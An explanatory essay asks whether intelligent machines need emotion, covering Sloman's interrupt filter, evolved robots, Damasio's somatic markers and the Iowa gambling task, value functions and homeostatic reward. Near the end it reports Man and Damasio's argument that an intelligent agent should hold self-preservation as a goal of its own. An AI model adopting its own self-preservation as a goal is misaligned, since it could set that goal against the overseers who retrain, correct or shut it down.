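The interrupt helps only if the signal gets past the filter. Suppose the nannies calculate intensity as 10 divided by the baby's distance from the ditch in metres. This baby crawls at 0.2 metres a second and starts 2 metres away, so the intensity starts at 5. If the threshold is 6, the signal gets through when the baby is 1.67 metres from the edge, with 8.3 seconds left, which is enough for a 7-second rescue. If the threshold is 8, the signal gets through at 1.25 metres, with 6.25 seconds left, and the baby falls in even though the nanny was reporting the danger all along. The highest threshold that saves this baby is about 7.1.

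A low threshold causes constant distraction. Suppose the threshold stays at 1, and routine reports with an insistence of 2 arrive every 3 seconds, each interrupting the assessment of the one before. An assessment takes 4 seconds, so after half a minute the nursemaid has started ten and finished none. A ditch signal gets 3 seconds of attention before a report about a baby old enough to leave the nursery displaces it. With the threshold at 6, the routine reports would wait in the queue, and the nursemaid would finish seven of them in the same half minute. Simon describes this failure in people, where an intense stimulus that persists can keep interrupting the response to itself, and behaviour becomes disorganised.

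For this baby, a threshold of 6 avoids both failures. But a baby that crawls twice as fast has only 7 seconds left when it is 2.8 metres away, and its signal then has an intensity of 3.6, so the nursemaid would lose the baby. Beaudoin and Sloman's rule has this weakness because it uses only distance, although their babies move at different speeds. Calculating intensity from the time left would solve the problem, and would require one more measurement but not an added emotion.

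In Sloman's theory, emotion arises when a goal keeps getting past the filter, or tends to, even after slower assessment has rejected it. Suppose the nursemaid has decided that it can't reach a baby in a far corner without abandoning three others. The nanny in that corner keeps signalling at full intensity, which repeatedly interrupts the rescue of the three. A person in this position would be frantic. The nursemaid's state results from having a crude filter in front of a slower process of assessment, so nobody had to add it. The state isn't useful, and a sensible designer would reduce the insistence of goals that the nursemaid has already rejected. Beaudoin has since studied the human version with Pudło and Hyniewska in *Mental Perturbance*, which treats worry, rumination and other repetitive thought as a loss of control over executive functions.

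This theory also explains why Beaudoin and Sloman don't call every interruption an emotion. They point out that people change plans all day, usually without emotion, and can replan "coldly" even when the goal is very important. They aim this objection at other psychologists, but it applies equally to Simon, who identified emotion with the interrupt.

### Robots with an "emotional circuit"

Parisi and Petrosino tested something similar in 2010 with simulated robots. *The other half of the embodied mind* (Parisi, 2011) describes the robots as round, with two wheels and a small neural network. They search for food, but from time to time a predator appears, and any robot that touches it dies. Nobody programmed the robots to flee, but in each generation a genetic algorithm copied the networks of the more successful robots with small random changes.

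One population had an ordinary network that connected the sensors to the wheels through a layer of internal units. The other had the same network plus an "emotional circuit", a few extra units that received input from the predator sensors and influenced the internal units or the wheels. The extra units had no bias, the constant input that shifts a unit's resting activity. Each became active only when its input reached a threshold, and could then stay active over later time steps. The thresholds and the persistence evolved with the rest of the network.

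The robots with the circuit lived longer. They stopped looking for food and fled as soon as the predator appeared, while the others were slower to switch. In four other tasks, robots had to choose between eating and drinking, eating and finding a mate, eating and tending their offspring, or eating and resting after an injury. Parisi reports that in all five tasks the robots with the circuit made better and faster choices and had higher fitness, but does not give the size of these differences.

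He distinguishes choosing which motivation to pursue from pursuing it well. A robot can be excellent at finding food and still die because it is slow to stop eating. The circuit seems to have helped with choosing.

It isn't clear which feature of the circuit helped. The circuit gave the network more units and a short memory, and could provide a more direct route from the predator sensors to the wheels. The memory may explain much of the benefit. These robots sense only what is in front of them, so a robot that turns to flee can no longer sense the predator. Without memory, it has no information that a predator is near, and it may start eating again if there is food ahead. A unit that stays active for a few more steps would keep it moving. Memory wouldn't explain why the robots with the circuit also reacted sooner, but a more direct route to the wheels might.

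A fair ablation therefore needs a comparison robot with as many units, connections and adjustable values as the emotional one, but without the feature under test. Several such robots would be worth evolving.

| Extra units in the comparison robot | What equal performance would suggest |
|---|---|
| Ordinary units with the same connections | The larger network or the direct route was enough |
| Units that persist but have no threshold | A short memory was enough |
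| Units with a threshold but no persistence | A sharp on-off switch was enough |
| Units with both features, connected to every sensor | The circuit doesn't have to be reserved for danger |

Each design would need many separate evolutionary runs, since a genetic algorithm can do well by chance. A simple test of the memory explanation would be to give all the robots sensors that face backwards. If the explanation is right, the circuit's advantage should shrink.

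Parisi could reply that by "emotion" he means thresholds and persistence, so evidence in favour of memory would also be evidence in favour of emotion. That is a reasonable use of the word. (He also calls such states "felt", meaning that they have a definite function in the robot's behaviour.) The advice to a designer would then be to add a few units that keep a danger signal active after the danger is out of sight. Nothing in the results suggests that the robot needs any other part of fear.

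### Fear units and a clock

In *Basic emotions and adaptation. A computational and evolutionary model*, Pacella, Ponticorvo and colleagues (2017) evolved a simulated version of the humanoid robot iCub. The robot looked at a board with 16 coloured circles and chose whether to store or discard each one. It was supposed to store them all in a safe trial and discard them all in a dangerous one, but the circles gave no clue to which kind of trial it was. A wrong choice brought a simulated electric shock and shortened the robot's life.

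The robot's network received a "safe sensation" that rose with each correct choice and a "fear sensation" that rose with each mistake. After *n* mistakes, the fear input was

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{3-10n/16}}$$

which is about 0.05 at the start, 0.25 after three mistakes and 0.53 after five. A third special input was a clock that rose over the 1,000 steps of the trial. The robots evolved to begin by storing circles, as if the board were safe, and to use the resulting sensations to decide what to do next.

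Pacella and colleagues compared five conditions. Some networks were feedforward, with no memory of earlier steps, and others were recurrent, with connections that carry activity from one step to the next. Some lacked the clock, and one condition varied the brightness of the circles as a distraction. These were the fitness scores after 5,000 generations:

| Network | With clock | Without clock |
|---|---|---|
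| Recurrent | 7.51 | 3.39 |
| Feedforward | 6.94 | −0.50 |
| Feedforward, varied brightness | 5.89 | not tested |

All five kept the fear and safety inputs, so the experiment doesn't measure what fear contributed. Removing those inputs would almost certainly worsen performance, because a feedforward network would then have no way to tell a safe trial from a dangerous one. But that would show only that a robot needs to know how its choices turned out, and a plain count of mistakes would provide the same information.

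Pacella and colleagues conclude that an internal sense of time was decisive for performance. The clock did make a large difference, but there is a complication. They made a correct choice worth more later in the trial, to leave time for exploration, and the reward followed the same curve as the clock:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{4-10t/1000}}$$

where *t* is the current step. A correct choice at step 100 earned about 5% of the maximum reward, and one at step 700 earned about 95%. The clock input was therefore also an exact gauge of how much a correct choice was worth at that moment.

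The test trials fit this reading, at least for the recurrent networks. Without the clock, fitness fell by more than half, but the best robot's correct choices fell only from 10.0 to 9.6 per safe trial and from 10.3 to 8.3 per dangerous one. It could still choose fairly well what to do, but had probably lost much of its ability to judge when doing it would increase fitness. The feedforward robot did much worse without the clock, making 2.2 correct choices per safe trial and 3.6 per dangerous one, so the clock mattered to its choices as well.

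An earlier robot by Gadanho and Hallam had more elaborate emotions. As Pacella and colleagues describe it, the robot learned by reinforcement and had units for fear, anger, happiness and sadness. Inputs such as hunger, pain and proximity drove these units, and a "hormone" layer adjusted which emotion dominated. The robot moved between emotions appropriately as its situation changed. Pacella and colleagues object that its designers chose its emotions in advance and linked each to a specific action, so nothing new could emerge.

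Designers put most useful components in deliberately, so for them it is a minor complaint that the emotion units were built in. It matters more whether those units do anything that their inputs couldn't do directly. A fair comparison would use a robot without emotions that has the same hunger, pain and proximity inputs and the same learning method, with an ordinary layer of equal size replacing the emotion and hormone layers. That robot would also need a rule for when to reconsider what it was doing, because a robot that never reconsiders will lose to one that does, whether or not emotion prompts the reconsidering.

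### Does a complex machine need a dedicated emotion system?

In the IBM report *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002) argue that Sloman gives emotion too small a part. They want a mechanism whose function is to produce emotional states. It would have a level of arousal, which narrows attention when high, and a valence, which marks an experience as good or bad for the system's goals. They say this would coordinate the layers of a mind, help it respond to new situations, and spare its designers from listing every trigger and response in advance.

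Alvarado and colleagues are partly right about the design burden. The nursery has eleven kinds of signal, so a designer who wrote a rule for each pair would need 55 rules, and more whenever a new kind appeared. A common scale avoids this, but insistence already provides one. A new signal needs only a rule for its own intensity, and the filter can then compare it with all the others. They also concede that a designer could call the coordinating processes something other than emotional without changing what they do, so part of the dispute is about names.

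They also read Sloman as saying that emotion, as a by-product, has no direct causal role in thought or behaviour. But being a by-product doesn't rule out such a role. In the nursery, the signal that keeps breaking through is a by-product of a crude filter, and it could cause three babies to die.

Their best evidence comes from people. Emotion affects human memory, perception and attention, and good moods help with some kinds of problem-solving in ways that alarms and conflicts over resources don't explain well. This is a good reason to try such a mechanism in a machine, but it doesn't show that the machine would need one. Human reasoning evolved in animals that already had emotions, and an engineer doesn't have to begin from that starting point.

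### A breakdown in the desert

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa goes further than IBM's researchers. His 2020 paper *Emotion in Future Intelligent Machines* argues that emotion is inseparable from cognition in people, and that robots will need to integrate the two much more closely to handle real-world problems. On this view, adding an emotion module to a finished robot would not be enough, because emotion should affect perception, planning and everything else.

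*Getting Emotional*, a post on the blog Conscious Entities, reports an argument about a car that breaks down in the desert. A sense of urgency will push the driver towards a quick fix, the argument goes, while a calm AI might waste time on a proper repair. The post replies that someone can recognise the urgency calmly, and that panic may well get in the way of finding a solution.

A planner could handle urgency without emotion if it were given the deadline. Suppose there is enough water for 6 hours. A proper repair takes 8 hours and has a 95% chance of success, while a patch takes 1 hour and has a 70% chance. A planner that compares only the chances of success will choose the proper repair. Adding the 6-hour limit makes it choose the patch, because the repair would take too long. The AI in Pessoa's example fails because it has no information about the time limit, and supplying that information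 is enough to correct its choice.

Pessoa's side has a better argument than the example suggests. Something has to supply the deadline and keep it up to date, since the water may last only 4 hours if the afternoon gets hotter. Parts of the machine besides the planner also need access to the deadline, so that the cameras look for tape and wire instead of inspecting the whole engine, the arm accepts a rough join, and a routine software update waits.

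If every part of the machine reads the deadline and adjusts to it, then the machine has an emotion-like state, even if that state is just a number of hours. The nursemaid's design comes close to this. When time is short, it can assess goals less thoroughly, accept incomplete plans and leave more details to the nannies, and its filter becomes stricter when its current goal is urgent. Pessoa therefore seems right that urgency should affect every part of a complicated machine, though his critic also seems right that this requires only calm bookkeeping.

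Sharing the deadline so widely also spreads errors. If a faulty gauge shows that the water has run out, every part of the machine will rush at once, whereas the same error in the planner alone would spoil one plan. The more processes depend on the estimate, the more carefully a designer should check it. The designer should also give the machine a way to return to normal when the estimate changes.

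Knowing the deadline also solves only part of the driver's problem. A planner can use it to choose between two repairs once it knows how long each will take. But a person could try hundreds of things on a dead car, and working out the time and chance of success for each could easily take longer than the water lasts.

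## Choosing when the options cannot all be worked out

Suppose the stranded driver can think of ten things to try at each stage of a repair, and the repair has five stages. That makes 100,000 possible plans. Comparing them at one second each would take nearly 28 hours, but the water will last only 6 hours. If the driver considers only the three most promising things at each stage, 243 plans remain, and comparing them takes about four minutes.

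The best general argument that intelligence needs emotion starts from the fact that a machine acting in an open-ended world nearly always has more options than it can examine. It can't reason its way to a shortlist, because working out which options deserve attention means examining them first. Something quicker has to mark options as promising or hopeless before the reasoning starts. According to the argument, emotion does this in people, and those who lose their emotions through brain damage make terrible decisions even though they can still reason. A machine would therefore need emotion for the same purpose.

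The first half of this argument is very hard to dispute because it is mostly counting. The evidence for the second half comes from a small number of patients and, to a surprising extent, from a card game.

### Elliot and the somatic marker

The best-known patient is a man Damasio calls Elliot in his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*. Surgeons had removed a brain tumour, along with frontal lobe tissue it had damaged. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, and could list several ways of handling an awkward social situation. At work, though, he could spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort papers by date or by size. He lost his job and then his savings, and described all this with hardly any sign of distress.

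Damasio suspected that Elliot's lack of emotion explained his bad decisions. According to *Descartes Error*, a set of reading notes on Damasio's book, he proposed that low affect had made Elliot's "decision-making landscape hopelessly flat". If sorting by date feels no better or worse than sorting by size, nothing ends the deliberation. Damasio also considered that the landscape might shift too much for any preference to last, perhaps because of a subtle defect in working memory.

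He developed this idea into the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). Suppose someone once lost a lot of money to a business partner who promised quick profits. The loss caused a bodily reaction, such as a tight stomach, and the brain linked that reaction with deals of this kind. When a similar deal comes up, the reaction returns, or the brain simulates it, and the person drops the deal before doing any sums. A good outcome in the past makes similar options attractive instead. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) explains that these markers can work whether or not the person is aware of them.

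### Four decks of cards

Damasio's group devised the Iowa gambling task to measure such decisions in the laboratory. A player receives a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws cards one at a time from any of four decks. Every card wins the player some money, but some also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, though the player doesn't know this in advance.

| Decks | Win on each card | Penalties per 10 cards | Net result per 10 cards |
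|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

A player who drew only from A and B would lose $2,500 over the game, more than the loan, while one who drew only from C and D would gain $2,500.

In an experiment published in 1997, the group also measured how well the players' skin conducted electricity, which it does better when a person sweats slightly. Healthy players began to sweat more in the five seconds before drawing from a bad deck, and to prefer the good decks, while they still couldn't tell the experimenters which decks were which. On average, they reported a hunch at about the 50th card and could explain the decks at about the 80th.

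Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, sweated after wins and losses as everyone else did, but not before choosing a card. They kept drawing from the bad decks, and several did so even after working out which decks were bad. Bechara and colleagues concluded that knowing the right choice isn't enough to make someone act on it.

### The horn and the engine

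Sloman thinks it is a fallacy to infer from such patients that intelligence needs emotion. He gives the example of a car with a dead battery. The horn makes no sound and the engine won't start, but nobody would conclude that engines need horns. Frontal lobe damage might likewise have disabled a mechanism that emotion and good decisions both depend on.

Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, suggests that this mechanism could be the control of attention. A person needs it both to manage a train of thought and to have emotions such as infatuation or humiliation, which on his account involve partly losing that control. He also makes a comparison with a computer that runs many programs at once and sometimes "thrashes", spending more time moving data in and out of memory than doing useful work. Damage that limited it to one program at a time would end the thrashing but also make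 the computer much less useful. But the thrashing never contributed to the computer's usefulness, and extra memory would reduce the thrashing while making the computer faster.

He concedes that the conclusion could be true even though the argument for it is bad. To find out, someone would have to remove emotion without changing anything else and see whether decisions get worse, but brain injuries rarely affect emotion alone.

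### What the players knew

*A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (Maia and McClelland, 2004) challenged the claim that players chose well before they knew why. Damasio's group had asked only open questions, such as what the players knew about the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland gave 20 students the same game but asked much more specific questions after the first 20 cards and then after every 10. The students rated each deck and estimated how much it paid, how often it carried a penalty and how large the penalty was. Someone who says that a deck pays $100 a card and takes $1,250 on one card in ten has enough information to work out that it loses $25 a card on average.

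In every round of questions, most of the students knew which decks had been best for them so far. They showed this more reliably in their answers than in their choices. Maia and McClelland asked another 20 students the original open questions and reproduced the original findings, so the difference in results seems to come from the questions.

The sweating has other possible explanations. Players may sweat because they already know that a deck is risky, or because they are reacting to the swings between winning and losing, which are largest in the bad decks. Maia and McClelland describe an experiment in which Tomb and colleagues gave the largest swings to the good decks instead. Players then sweated more before drawing from the good decks, but still chose them more often. Damasio's side answered that the sweat could now reflect a positive marker. That may be right, but then a player couldn't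 use sweat alone to decide whether to take a card.

Maia and McClelland suspect that even the patients' poor play has a narrower cause, which is trouble changing what they do when the rewards change. One of the bad decks pays $100 nine times in a row before its first penalty, a loss of $1,250, so players have to stop choosing a deck that had been making them money. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy players.

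Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis is about an emotional signal that helps turn knowledge into action, not about how much players consciously know. The patients who knew which decks were bad and still chose them seem to lack this signal. Bechara and colleagues also argued that giving up a habit requires a "stop" signal, which is itself a somatic marker. The first point is a good one. The second saves the hypothesis, but if every signal that stops a habit counts as emotional, it is hard to see what result could count against the theory.

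Maia and McClelland (2005) answered with evidence close to what Sloman's objection requires. In the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, one region produces automatic bodily responses and another controls learned actions, and damage can affect either function without the other. The ventromedial cortex also has separate outputs to the centres that control the body and to the striatum, which helps select actions. A single injury there could easily cut both, just as a dead battery disables both a car's horn and its engine. When Maia and McClelland wrote, nobody had tested this explanation within the ventromedial cortex. The amygdala result also separates actions only from bodily responses, so it won't persuade someone who thinks emotion is more than a bodily response.

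*Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (Wright and Rakow, 2023) describes a result that supports the defenders. Turnbull and colleagues gave the card game to people with schizophrenia, who did as well as healthy players over the first 100 cards. When the good decks then changed, the performance of those with the most severe negative symptoms fell almost to chance. So it seems someone can do well at the original game but adapt poorly to new rewards.

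Later studies have found a weaker link between sweating and success than the first did. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, combined 15 studies of healthy people and found a correlation of 0.22 between sweating before a choice and success in the game, which accounts for about 5% of the differences between players. In the eight studies that compared good and bad decks directly, the effect was only 0.10, and even that may be too high, because studies that find no effect often stay unpublished. In Wright and Rakow's experiments, which used two options whose odds changed without warning, sweating before a choice didn't reliably predict good play. But each experiment had only 36 people, so it could easily have missed an effect this small.

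Researchers also disagree about how much the hypothesis depends on the card game. Dunn and Lawrence think the evidence comes largely from the game, while Bechara and colleagues say that the main evidence came from patients like Elliot and that the game only added support. Maia and McClelland claim only that nothing so far requires the hypothesis, not that they have disproved it. The patients do show that people can know which option is better and fail to choose it, but it is much less clear that whatever normally connects knowing to choosing has to be an emotion. Bechara and colleagues themselves point out that in some tasks, patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people.

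### A program at the card table

A simple program can play the Iowa game by keeping a running average of what each deck has paid, usually drawing from the deck with the highest average, and occasionally trying another. On the deck with the late penalty, the average is $100 for the first nine cards and drops to minus $25 on the tenth, so the program switches to another deck. It doesn't need an extra signal to connect knowledge with action, because its knowledge consists of the averages it uses to choose a deck.

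Now suppose the program stores only the latest result from each deck. It leaves the bad deck after the big loss but goes back as soon as a later draw from that deck pays $100. Bechara and colleagues report that their patients also leave a bad deck after a loss but return to it sooner and more often than healthy players do. They cite an analysis by Stout, which found that the most recent outcome influenced the patients' choices more than the whole record did. This doesn't prove that the patients have a short memory for outcomes, but a designer who sees this failure in a machine should check how it combines old and new results before deciding that it needs feelings.

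### Judging a half-finished job

In the card game, every draw has an immediate result. Most jobs aren't like that, and a machine that gets feedback only at the end will learn slowly. A value function helps by giving the machine a learned estimate of how well things will go from the present situation onward.

Suppose an AI system has to fix a fault in a shopping website. At the end, an automatic test gives it 1 if the site works and 0 if it doesn't. The system has learned from many attempts at similar jobs roughly how often each kind of situation led to success.

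| Situation | Estimated chance of success | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Job just begun | 0.40 | |
| Fault reproduced | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Wrong part of the program rewritten | 0.15 | −0.45 |
| Rewrite undone and real cause found | 0.80 | +0.65 |

The change after each step serves as a learning signal. In symbols,

$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s)$$

where *V(s)* is the estimate before the step, *V(s′)* is the estimate after it, and *r* is any reward received on the way, which here is zero until the final test. The bad rewrite produces a signal of −0.45 at once, so the system can learn to avoid it next time.

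Without a value function, the system gets no signal until the test. If the rewrite comes at step 100 of 1,000, the signal comes 900 steps later. Worse, if the job succeeds, simple training methods reward every step, including the rewrite. These mistakes in assigning credit tend to average out, but only over many attempts.

The system can also use these estimates to make a shortlist. Before acting, it can estimate the value of ten possible next steps, discard the seven lowest, and reason carefully about the other three. The driver in the desert needed a shortlist like this, and a somatic marker is supposed to provide roughly the same thing. Like somatic markers, the estimates depend on experience, so the system may make a confident but worthless estimate in a situation unlike anything in its past.

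### Sutskever's suggestion

In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 podcast interview, Patel discussed this comparison with Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling any emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man was still articulate and did fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. This sounds like Elliot, though Sutskever didn't name him. Patel suggested that the man had lost something like a value function. Asked what emotions correspond to in machine learning, Sutskever said "some kind of a value function thing", but added that there was no great analogy.

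He later said, more carefully, that emotions may modulate the human value function in some important way that evolution has hardcoded. He thinks emotions are useful in so many situations because they are fairly simple. They can also mislead. His example was hunger, if that counts as an emotion, which guides people badly where food is plentiful.

Patel doubted that a value function would be easy to learn for long jobs. Programmers often pursue a wrong idea, then go back and change something, so it can be hard to tell midway through an attempt how it will end. In the website example, the bad rewrite might have helped by ruling out one cause of the fault. Sutskever replied that learning such a function might be difficult but that deep learning could do it.

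*Sutskever refuses to answer the Q* complains instead that Sutskever named an ability without explaining how to build it. Patel had asked him how a machine could learn as a teenager learns to drive, in about ten hours and without a teacher scoring every move, and Sutskever answered that teenagers have a value function. The complaint is fair, and Sutskever said in the interview that he had opinions on the underlying principle but couldn't freely discuss them.

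His most important remark about need was that anything a system can do with a value function it can also do without one, only more slowly. So even if emotions are the human value function, his view implies that they make learning more efficient, not that intelligence requires them. His evidence about people also comes from a single patient, so it is open to Sloman's objection about the horn.

Like an emotion, a value function quickly evaluates a situation as good or bad without working through every consequence. But its estimate doesn't persist, because the system calculates a new one for each situation. It also requires no bodily change, and its effects are usually narrow, since the number goes only to the learning rule or to whatever chooses the next step. Fear after a near miss on the motorway, by contrast, may make someone drive more slowly, grip the wheel and turn off the radio for the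 next half hour.

The lack of persistence can let a model repeat its mistakes. Sutskever described a coding model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. An estimate based only on the current version of the program might give both versions the same score every time. To avoid this loop, the model needs a lasting record of what it has already tried, which could be a plain list.

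A designer could give the estimate wider effects. When it dropped from 0.60 to 0.15, the system might spend the next hour saving a backup before each change, considering more alternatives and asking a person for help sooner. That would meet the definition of an emotion-like state and might well be worth having in a system that can do expensive damage. A fair test would compare this system with one that always took these precautions and one that took them only at the moment the estimate dropped.

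Bodily reactions look easier to leave out. In *Can Computers Have Emotions?*, from a 2004 debate in Edinburgh, the philosopher Andy Clark used the card game to argue that emotions are perceptions of bodily reactions, which serve as a quick, rough guide to what is going on in the world. He would therefore build an emotional machine to read its own bodily reactions. But he also suggested that people get this information indirectly because evolution saved resources by building new functions on top of old ones, and that a better-designed system might bypass the body. Sloman, on the same panel, thought that machines making urgent decisions in unfamiliar disasters would need motivation and evaluation, but not emotions.

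### Twenty-seven hours of work

Software jobs are a good test of how a system chooses when it cannot work out every option, because at almost every point a program could be changed in far more ways than any system could examine. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that public models had reached up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written early in 2026, a forecaster had expected about 24 hours by the end of the year.

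Nobody designed emotions into these models, yet they can complete a job that would take a skilled person more than three working days, which they couldn't do by examining every option. This refutes the claim that a designer has to build in emotion before a machine can narrow down its choices.

The models may still rely on something like emotion. They learned from enormous amounts of human writing and may have acquired emotion-like states from it, as Anthropic's findings about emotion concepts suggest. Researchers could test this by suppressing the models' representations of those concepts and measuring the time horizon again. If it stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that the models don't need the representations for this work. If it fell, Sloman's objection would apply again, because suppressing them might also have damaged something else the work depends on.

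The tasks are also more clearly defined than most real work, which draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained and well specified, and that a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer with little background could finish in two hours. Elliot also did well on clearly defined tests, but he could not cope with what Damasio called the "ongoing, open-ended, uncertain evolution of real-life situations". A 27-hour software job is much more like those situations than an intelligence test is, because each change affects what the model can do next. But someone else still chooses the job, decides what counts as success and keeps the computer running until the job is done.

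## Keeping itself intact and learning without instructions

A robot that spends a year mapping a flooded mine has nobody to keep it running. It has to find its own power, detect damage to itself and learn about hazards its designers never saw. Drives look more plausible here than in any of the earlier tasks, because maintaining itself is now part of the robot's job.

Some robots already look after themselves in a small way. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, though *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) points out that people don't readily credit it with feelings for this. The vacuum's rule is about as simple as the watering device's, and it works because the designer knew in advance where the power would come from.

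The mantis robot mentioned earlier had more needs to balance. Arkin's *Moving Up the Food Chain* reports that its hunger and sex drive rose steadily with time, hunger twice as fast, and that each returned to zero when the robot reached an orange object (prey) or a purple one (a mate). A hungry robot therefore approached food that it would otherwise have ignored. Fear jumped to a high value when a green object, standing for a predator, came into view, and dropped to zero when the object left view. One obvious weakness is that the robot stopped fearing a predator as soon as it looked away. A bigger limitation for an explorer is that the designers had already decided that orange meant food.

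Adding more emotions can also backfire. Cañamero's *Embodied Robot Models for Interdisciplinary Emotion Research* (2019) describes simulated agents with survival variables, artificial hormones and a set of basic emotions. The emotions normally helped keep the variables in range, but too much anger could make an agent bump into things and harm itself.

### Reward as a fall in need

Nobody can give an explorer a full list of what will help or harm it, so it has to learn by trial and error, and for that it needs a reward. Usually a designer decides what earns one. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the needs of the body instead. They define the drive, *D*, as the distance of the internal variables from their set points, and reward as the fall in *D*. For an animal that has to regulate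 its energy *e* and its water *w*, both with a set point of 10, the simplest version is

$$D=\sqrt{(10-e)^2+(10-w)^2}, \qquad r=D_{\text{before}}-D_{\text{after}}$$

The table shows what a meal worth 3 units of energy earns in different conditions.

| Energy and water before | *D* before | *D* after the meal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 9 | 4.12 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| 10 and 9 | 1.00 | 3.16 | −2.16 |
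| 6 and 2 | 8.94 | 8.06 | 0.88 |

The same food is good for a hungry animal and bad for a full one. In the last row, the animal is as hungry as in the first but also very thirsty, and the meal is worth only a third as much. Drinking 3 units would bring a reward of 2.54, so the animal learns to drink first without a separate rule for ranking the two needs. For a robot, the two needs could be battery charge and cooling water.

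Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising this reward over time is the same as minimising deviations from the set points, provided that the agent discounts the future, meaning it values a later reward less than an immediate one. Suppose a robot with a full water tank lets its energy fall from 10 to 1 and then recharges. It loses 9 points of reward as its energy falls and gains 9 when it recharges. Without discounting, the total is zero, the same as if it had stayed at 10, so it has no reason to avoid running almost flat. If it counts the later gain at 90%, the total is −0.9, and staying charged is better. The penalty for losing energy is also necessary, because a robot rewarded only for recharging would learn to drain its battery on purpose.

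The agent can also learn to act before a need arises. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, a cue came an hour before a dose of alcohol that lowered body temperature, and the agent learned to start warming up at the cue. A robot could learn to charge fully before entering a long tunnel in the same way, whereas the owner of a watering device has to set it for a holiday before leaving.

Trial and error is dangerous when an error can be fatal. Keramati and Gutkin address this danger with a simulated agent that starts 30 units from its set point and moves one unit at a time. It moves at random at first, but long runs in one direction are unlikely, and it learns from each step which direction is worse. One agent never went more than 40 units from the set point in a million steps. Among 100,000 agents that took 1,500 steps each, the furthest any went was 61 units. These results are reassuring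 only if the fatal distance is greater than 61 units and harm builds up gradually on the way there. A robot at the edge of a mine shaft can't learn from a small mistake, so it needs a built-in rule about edges.

Another problem with combining all the needs into one distance is that meeting one need can offset a fatal lack in another. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* argues that needs are different in kind, since an animal in a burning building can't make up for a lack of oxygen by staying cool. In the example above, a robot with no energy and a full water tank has a *D* of 10, while one with 2.9 units of each has a *D* of 10.04. The first robot therefore counts as better off, although it has stopped for good. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula has adjustable exponents, and raising them gives large deviations more weight. With fourth powers instead of squares,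 the sums are 10,000 and about 5,082, so the first robot correctly counts as worse off. A hard lower limit on energy would be safer than raising the exponents.

The reward also depends on the agent's estimate of how an outcome will affect it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate this from taste, which would explain why they seek saccharin even though it has no calories. A reviewer for eLife, the journal that published the theory, objected that obesity and drug-taking don't look homeostatic at all. Misleading sensations can explain some of this behaviour, and they would be a problem for robots too. A robot that treats the click of a charging contact as energy gained may sit for days on a dead charger, so it should measure the charge in its battery instead.

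Researchers have since tried homeostatic reward in robots. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of calculating the reward and found that basing it on the change in drive worked best. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) review work on a physical robot and simulations in which agents learned to move their whole bodies only because they had to reach food.

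Most walking robots manage without homeostatic reward. *AI-driven quadruped robots*, a 2026 review, explains that designers commonly subtract penalties from the robot's reward for costs such as motor effort or battery drain, and that too large a penalty slows the robot's gait or makes it less robust. A fixed penalty stays the same whether the battery is full or nearly empty, so a homeostatic reward, which changes with the robot's condition, is useful if nobody is there to adjust the settings.

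### Machines that can fall apart

Damasio, whose patients appeared in the last section, has proposed machines that regulate themselves as living bodies do, drawing on soft robotics (Man and Damasio, 2019, *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*). He and Man observe that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking "whose goals?" They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as a goal of its own. They expect the machines they propose to have equivalents of feelings and to work better in a range of environments.

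Beyond homeostatic reward, this includes vulnerability, which *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines as a circle in which a bad internal state makes itself harder to correct. For instance, a robot with a cold battery may be too slow to reach the place where it could warm up. In the energy and water example, by contrast, an animal with a *D* of 9 could still think as well as one with a *D* of 1.

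Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested vulnerability in a neural network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. The "body" at risk was the network's learning rate, which sets how much it changes after each example. The rate started at 0.005. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network could "ingest" the digit it had just classified or reject it. Ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raised the rate by 0.0005, and ingesting one from 0 to 4 lowered it by the same amount. To choose, the network simulated learning from its recent images at the current rate and at the changed rate. It ingested the digit if the changed rate gave better accuracy.

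Meanwhile, the experimenters repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that, for example, every picture of a 0 now counted as a 9. They compared the homeostatic network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose learning rate drifted at random, running each 20 times.

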